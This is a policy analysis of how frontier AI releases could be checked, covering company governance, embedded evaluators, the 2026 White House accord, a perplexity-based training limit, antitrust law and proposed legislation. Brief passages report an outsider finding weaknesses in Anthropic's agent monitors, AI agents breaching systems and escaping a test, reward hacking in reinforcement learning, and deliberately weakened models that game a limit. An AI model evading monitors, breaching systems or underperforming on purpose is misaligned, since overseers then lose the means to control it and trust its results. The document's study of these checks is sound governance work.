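Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its filing, public shareholders will have almost no control over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs.

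The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. Giving it away would weaken their financial reasons to release a model early, though the remaining 20% would still be worth a lot of money. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This structure protects Anthropic quite well from impatient investors, who can sell their shares but cannot replace the directors. It offers less protection if the founders want to release a model, because the main check on them is the trust. The trust's main power is to choose directors, who could withhold the model or replace the chief executive, but the model might be released before this process is finished. The trust comes closest to a veto when it has to approve a Risk Report that relies on the danger from rivals' models. Its powers have no end date, but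 an amendment could reduce them.

Anthropic has not announced any case of the trust blocking a release. The trust might still have some influence, since executives may avoid proposing things it would reject. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening or the trust agrees to everything.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, although it owned only about 26% of the business at the time. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

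The committee that can halt a release belongs to the Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Nearly all the other Foundation directors sat on both, so most of the people overseeing the company were also running it.

The two delays Kolter described in court are the closest either company's overseers are publicly known to have come to blocking a release. It is unclear from his testimony whether the leadership could have refused them.

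OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to enforce it. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them expecting jobs at Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, and the board explained itself badly. But a board that stopped a valuable model could face the same threat, especially if employees owned shares whose price depended on that model.

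### Whether staff can act as a check

Employees often learn about a problem before the board does. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In company emails, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

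Employees can also act together across companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included OpenAI's head of safety and Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic endorsed the letter, so its employees risked little by signing.

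OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is a harder test. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts:

| OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|
| An investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information | They dispute this, and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety |
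| The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job |

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share something a rule forbids while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for similar breaches.

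The dismissals could affect other employees whoever was right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. Clear written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would help, although the company would still write those rules.

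### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can rely less on employees volunteering information. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require them to do the same.

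Embedded evaluators could see much of what outsiders currently can't, such as when a training run begins, whether a pause really stops it, and how staff use an unreleased model. Amodei considers such access essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

Evaluators had already done some work of this kind, mostly as separate projects. METR lists several with Anthropic from early 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covers automated AI research. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review and received data about the Hugging Face incident.

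The three-week project shows that an outsider with good access can find things the company has missed, but not what happens when an evaluator thinks a model should not be released and the company disagrees. Amodei's evaluators would check and report, and the company would still decide whether to release the model.

Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside bank employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks cooperate because they fear heavy fines.

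The Wells Fargo case shows how much this power matters. In 2018, after the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the Fed was satisfied that it had improved its controls. The restriction lasted until 2025. It was a form of pacing, since the bank could keep operating in the meantime. No embedded evaluator could impose anything similar on Anthropic.

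Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

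He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

Karpf is right that access alone doesn't force a company to do anything. Better detection helps only if the company loses something when caught. If evaluators can report only to its executives, it might lose almost nothing.

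Government power is not always enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems and had the power to act but did not act quickly enough.

Even without a law, Anthropic could make its evaluators harder to ignore. It could sign multi-year contracts with them, pay into a fund that a third party uses to hire them, and allow them to tell the public if it restricts their access. It could also let them report directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace directors. These measures would make removing the evaluators slower and more embarrassing, but would not give them a veto.

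### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies and President Trump signed a two-page document in which the companies promised the US government that they would have outside checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly two names for one agreement, because both articles describe the same meeting, signatories and duties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

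The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. Neither did any Chinese developer. The document describes four layers of control:

| Who acts | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Staff who run the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from breaking into other systems |
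| A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The document allows that governments might eventually write its measures into law.

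The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by asking for an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. But none of its four duties requires a company to hold back a model. A company could find a serious problem, report it to the committee, and release the model while its staff worked on a repair. The Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, included a promise not to deploy a model if the risks were too high.

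Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the agreement isn't legally binding and names no auditors. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

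Opinions differ on whether the agreement is a reasonable start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the danger.

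The board committee could have more effect than expected, despite the lack of penalties. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, might face a similar lawsuit if they ignored an auditor's warning about a dangerous model. However, such lawsuits rarely succeed, and they usually follow a disaster.

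The accord is at least public. In August the government and leading AI companies had agreed on a separate voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government did not publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Smaller AI companies complained about the secrecy, which also prevents outsiders from holding companies to the framework's terms.

### A shared limit on training

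None of these arrangements specifies when companies should slow down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for building AI use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore be an early sign of new abilities.

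A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability were always one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

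Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 the first time and 0.2 the second. The two values are 0.22 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is about 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5.

OpenAI took its measurements after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, using some of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. The first two rows below come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the last from Pachocki's forecast:

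| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What happened, or what Pachocki expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot specify |

Log-perplexity has recently started to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The rate of decline was about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. Improving from 0.70 to 0.68 would take less than seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one, so companies would have little time to negotiate a limit once they got close to it.

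Some of this acceleration may not be real. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. He has not chosen a number for that limit, though he expects new abilities to appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would not cross the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, a method he expects to become less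 reliable as models improve.

This is an if-then commitment with an unusually early trigger, because a company can measure perplexity during pre-training, long before it can test a finished model for dangerous abilities. A numerical trigger is also harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "highly capable", if everyone measures perplexity the same way.

### Why companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare

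Companies' average loss figures are not currently comparable because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. The second model would seem far more advanced, and might have to stop while the first continued.

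Companies could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens. They would also need to use the same test, because some code is more predictable than other code. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan warned that each company had tested its models on its own code.

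Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a common test. The body would have to keep the test secret, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly low score.

A company might also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Anyone would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden abilities.

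### Capability that grows after pre-training

Even if perplexity were measured better, it would not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A perplexity limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give both models a loss of about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability.

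Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. A limit based on those scores that allowed GPT-4 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Because this training rewards results, it can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Larsen and colleagues think further training might be enough to turn a current pre-trained model into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could probably build more capable ones without breaking the limit.

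Companies would also keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in place. If one of them broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, capability could then rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues accept that almost any slowdown has this problem, but still think the extra time would be worth having.

Pachocki himself recognised several of these difficulties, including how hard it is to compare companies and how little perplexity reveals about training after the first stage. He also pointed out that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some text is impossible to predict. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, preferably with a limit on new training methods as well. They argue that companies currently have no common standard, and that an imperfect one could be improved later.

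That argument is persuasive only if someone can enforce the standard. Larsen and colleagues observe that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit. Without such a judge, each company would measure its own models and decide whether it had crossed the limit. Kaplan's reply is stronger on this point because, according to The Rupture Brief, he included embedded evaluators.

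### A standards body for frontier AI

A permanent organisation could run the common test and judge the results. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its member firms. It writes rules, inspects firms and investigates complaints, and it can fine or expel members. Expulsion is a serious penalty because US law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

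An industry body of this kind can pay more than a government agency usually does and can change its technical rules faster. Evaluators would also work for that body rather than for the company they were inspecting, which would answer part of Karpf's objection about pay. But AI companies would still fund it, and the largest might write rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Without a law requiring membership, an AI company could refuse to join an industry body, or could quit when a decision went against it. A voluntary body could inspect its members and publish the results, but it could not stop a release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it has no power over what its members release.

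The September accord commits the companies to regular meetings on standards. Sam Altman suggested in November that they could discuss perplexity as part of that work. The meetings could produce a common test fairly soon, but they could not by themselves make a company abide by the result.

Private standards can carry real penalties when businesses depend on each other. The main payment card companies require shops to follow a common set of security rules. A shop that breaks them may have to pay charges under its contract with its bank, or lose the ability to accept cards. Large customers and insurers could similarly insist that an AI developer follow the standards body's rules. Nvidia could have even more influence by selling chips only to developers that complied, but it would lose sales and has little reason to volunteer.

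### How competition law limits agreements

Companies may also break the law by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat the most harmful agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or reduce output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the benefits and harms to competition. Companies can face large fines, executives can go to prison, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

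An agreement by OpenAI and Anthropic to release nothing for three months would look a lot like an agreement to reduce output, and their good intentions might not help them. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it stopped its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not make an exception for itself.

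This strictness is justified because companies can also agree to delay things that make people safer. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. They settled the case without admitting to it. If courts accepted every claim that a joint delay served the public, companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

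The law leaves room for other kinds of restraint:

| What AI companies might do | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to pause | Very low |
| Several companies ask the government to slow them all down | Very low, since the law protects joint requests to government |
| They share methods for testing and securing models | Usually low, if they do not also share prices or release plans |
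| They write a safety standard that any company can adopt | Moderate, depending on its effect on competition |
| They promise each other not to train or release above a set level of ability | High |

Pachocki's limit could fall into either of the last two rows. Kaplan describes it as something companies could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a contract between them. But if each company announced that it would stop only if its rivals did, a court might infer an agreement.

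In a stag hunt, each company would hold back if it were sure that the others would. Promising each other to do so would help most, but a firm exchange of promises is also what competition law is most likely to prohibit. A company can reduce the problem by publishing its own policy and letting evaluators confirm that it complies. Its rivals can then see that it has stopped without having to negotiate, but they have no guarantee that it will not start again.

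Even without new legislation, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer reduces the risk of prosecution, though it does not stop a customer or a competitor from suing.

The US Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives those who follow them a legal defence against competition lawsuits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify, since the act is mainly meant to increase production.

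## Laws that could replace company promises

A company can't rewrite a law the way it can quickly rewrite its own safety framework. A law can also limit every developer at once, so the companies don't need an agreement among themselves that might break competition law. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 only make developers publish their plans and report accidents, but stronger proposals would let a government stop a model.

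| Law or proposal | Who can stop a model | What they judge | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Only the company | Safety, by the company's own rules | A new model, a serious incident or a fixed reporting date | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, in force | The company, or the European Commission | Safety | A very large model on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |
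| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | The company, or the US Secretary of Commerce | Safety, while outside assessors also compare benefits with risks | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution |
| Amodei's plan of November 2026 | The government | Safety | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | A ban on training or release |
| Approval of medicines | A government agency | Whether the product works, then whether its benefits outweigh its risks | Any new medicine | No sale, or withdrawal from sale |
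| Liability | Usually nobody beforehand | Whether the company took reasonable care | Harm to someone | Compensation |

Only the medicines system makes the seller prove that the product works, which is a question of feasibility. That system and the FRONTIER Act both weigh benefits, so they partly address desirability. Under the other rules, a harmless model could pass even if it were useless.

### California's disclosure law

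SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days
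- regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks it.

The duty to follow the framework is a real change, because a company that broke its own safety rules before 2026 usually risked only its reputation. But the company still writes those rules, and it can loosen them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law does little to discourage rewriting. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as OpenAI does with its *Preparedness Framework*.

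SB 53 does not let California officials delay or withdraw a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar disclosure laws in New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that when the company chose this approach, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He argued that a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks, while disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules.

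### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

An EU code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to set limits on risk in advance, go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable, and send regulators a report on the model. The companies made a similar promise at Seoul and still choose their own limits, but in the EU a regulator can challenge their choices.

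That regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission will usually act only once people are using the model. That is too late if the developer has published the weights.

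The duty to report incidents also has gaps. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software. It has not said whether it told the EU about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this. The duty applies to "serious incidents", which the law defines by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's escape from a test may not meet this definition if it does little damage, even though regulators could learn a great deal from it.

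### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create national rules in the United States. Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, led the work on it. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
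| Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, both over three years | Give a licensed outside assessor continuous access |

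The federal minimum standards would partly fix the weakness in California's law, because a company could not rewrite its framework to fall below them.

The assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would treat precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is the comparison of benefit with expected harm described earlier, and OpenAI's own framework does not require it.

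The comparison is still incomplete because it counts only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds would be left out, even though every small convenience could count as a benefit. The definition also leaves open how to compare a life with a convenience, and whether the people at risk must be among those who benefit.

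A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. Assessors would have to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating, so an assessor who waited for that announcement might not have referred the model until after its release. Continuous access should let assessors start earlier.

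The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the 90-day order only after a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas in a safety case the company has to show that its model is safe. A company that defied a 90-day order for its full length could owe $900 million for a single violation, and anyone who deliberately broke an order would commit a crime.

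The bill also gives assessors a reason to report problems. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to work for the companies they inspect, since an assessor that approved a dangerous model to please its client could lose its whole business.

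OpenAI supports parts of the bill. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company had never before endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress to require evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June it had proposed building a federal framework out of state laws, an approach that *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls "reverse federalism".

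The main dispute is over what would happen to those state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if it proved too weak, states could no longer correct it.

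### The bill's prospects and its competitors

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the companies' calls for regulation since September had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement". The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

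Congress has several other proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which, according to Mollenkamp, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A proposal from Senator Blackburn's office focuses on chatbots and protecting children, and would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, with 20 years in prison for developers who break the ban. President Trump's June executive order set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

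Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft has harm thresholds similar to the FRONTIER Act's but gives the final decision to a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence in court before anyone could stop a release. That would better protect companies from an arbitrary official, but it could also allow a dangerous model to reach the public while the lawyers prepared their case, unless the court could order a temporary halt.

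Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the president can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate because they have seen what came of inaction.

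### How regulators approve medicines

Drug regulators have more experience than anyone in making companies wait to sell a product. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

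A company now tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a small group of people to find a safe dose. Larger trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in similar groups of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results to determine whether the drug works and, if so, whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. The agency may accept hair loss and nausea from a cancer drug but not from a headache pill.

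Thalidomide's later history shows why the use matters. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients all registered and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. The agency accepted the drug for these patients under strict controls, though it would have been indefensible as a remedy for morning sickness.

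### What carries over to a model with countless uses

Several parts of the FDA's drug approval system would suit frontier AI. The company has to provide the evidence, a public agency makes the decision, and the agency can attach conditions or withdraw its approval. A regulator could reserve a model's advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders, much as the FDA restricted thalidomide.

The requirement to prove that a product works is harder to transfer from drugs to AI. A drug company tests a pill for one disease, whereas people use a frontier model to write software, plan lessons, check contracts and do thousands of other things. No agency could run a trial for each use, but it could demand evidence only about the dangerous abilities. The developer of a model like Astra, for example, might have to show that the model would help defenders more than attackers.

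Drug trials also measure what happens to patients who take the drug as directed. The worst harm from an AI model may come from one user in a million who is trying to cause it, and a trial with ordinary volunteers would probably miss that person.

Regulators can still review specific products that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Their makers can get planned changes approved in advance, which would be useful for AI models that developers update often. But most of these devices do one narrow job, and none used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

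Speed is another difficulty. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in both the United States and Europe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. However, much of a drug's wait is spent seeing whether patients get better or worse, whereas many tests of an AI model take hours or days.

### What Amodei proposed in June and November

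In his June essay, Amodei proposed rules modelled mainly on aviation. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. A government agency could do the testing or authorise private organisations to do it.

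Under Amodei's plan, the government would judge four kinds of danger and leave the benefits to the market. Aviation regulation is similar, in that a regulator decides whether an airliner is safe to fly and lets airlines and passengers decide whether anyone needs it. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, which could call for stricter rules.

By November he wanted rules that applied well before release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They have five parts:

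1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it licensed, would examine each model and could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
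5. Models above set levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic CEO Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen, and its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

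If each model helps to build a much stronger successor, a company could complete at most four such steps a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. A longer wait would therefore firmly limit the number of steps, while a 14-day wait would matter only if AI research became astonishingly fast.

A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made a model "much stronger" than the last. The law would have to count the total improvement across those steps. It would also need embedded evaluators to check which model the company's researchers were using.

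### Making companies pay for harm

Courts can already make a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even if no official has to approve its products. In the United States, a victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The EU is making some claims easier. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

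Liability has an advantage over a list of banned dangers because it also covers harms that lawmakers did not foresee. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents, including warnings that managers ignored.

Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In the earlier example, a release has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Suppose the company's assets are worth only 100 units and courts always make it pay what it can. Safeguards that cost 3 units would reduce that chance to 0.5%.

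| | Expected harm to everyone | Expected payment by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 20 | 2 |
| With safeguards | 5 | 0.5 |
| Saving | 15 | 1.5 |

The safeguards would benefit the public by five times what they cost, but a company that considered only its own money would not buy them, because it would spend 3 to save 1.5.

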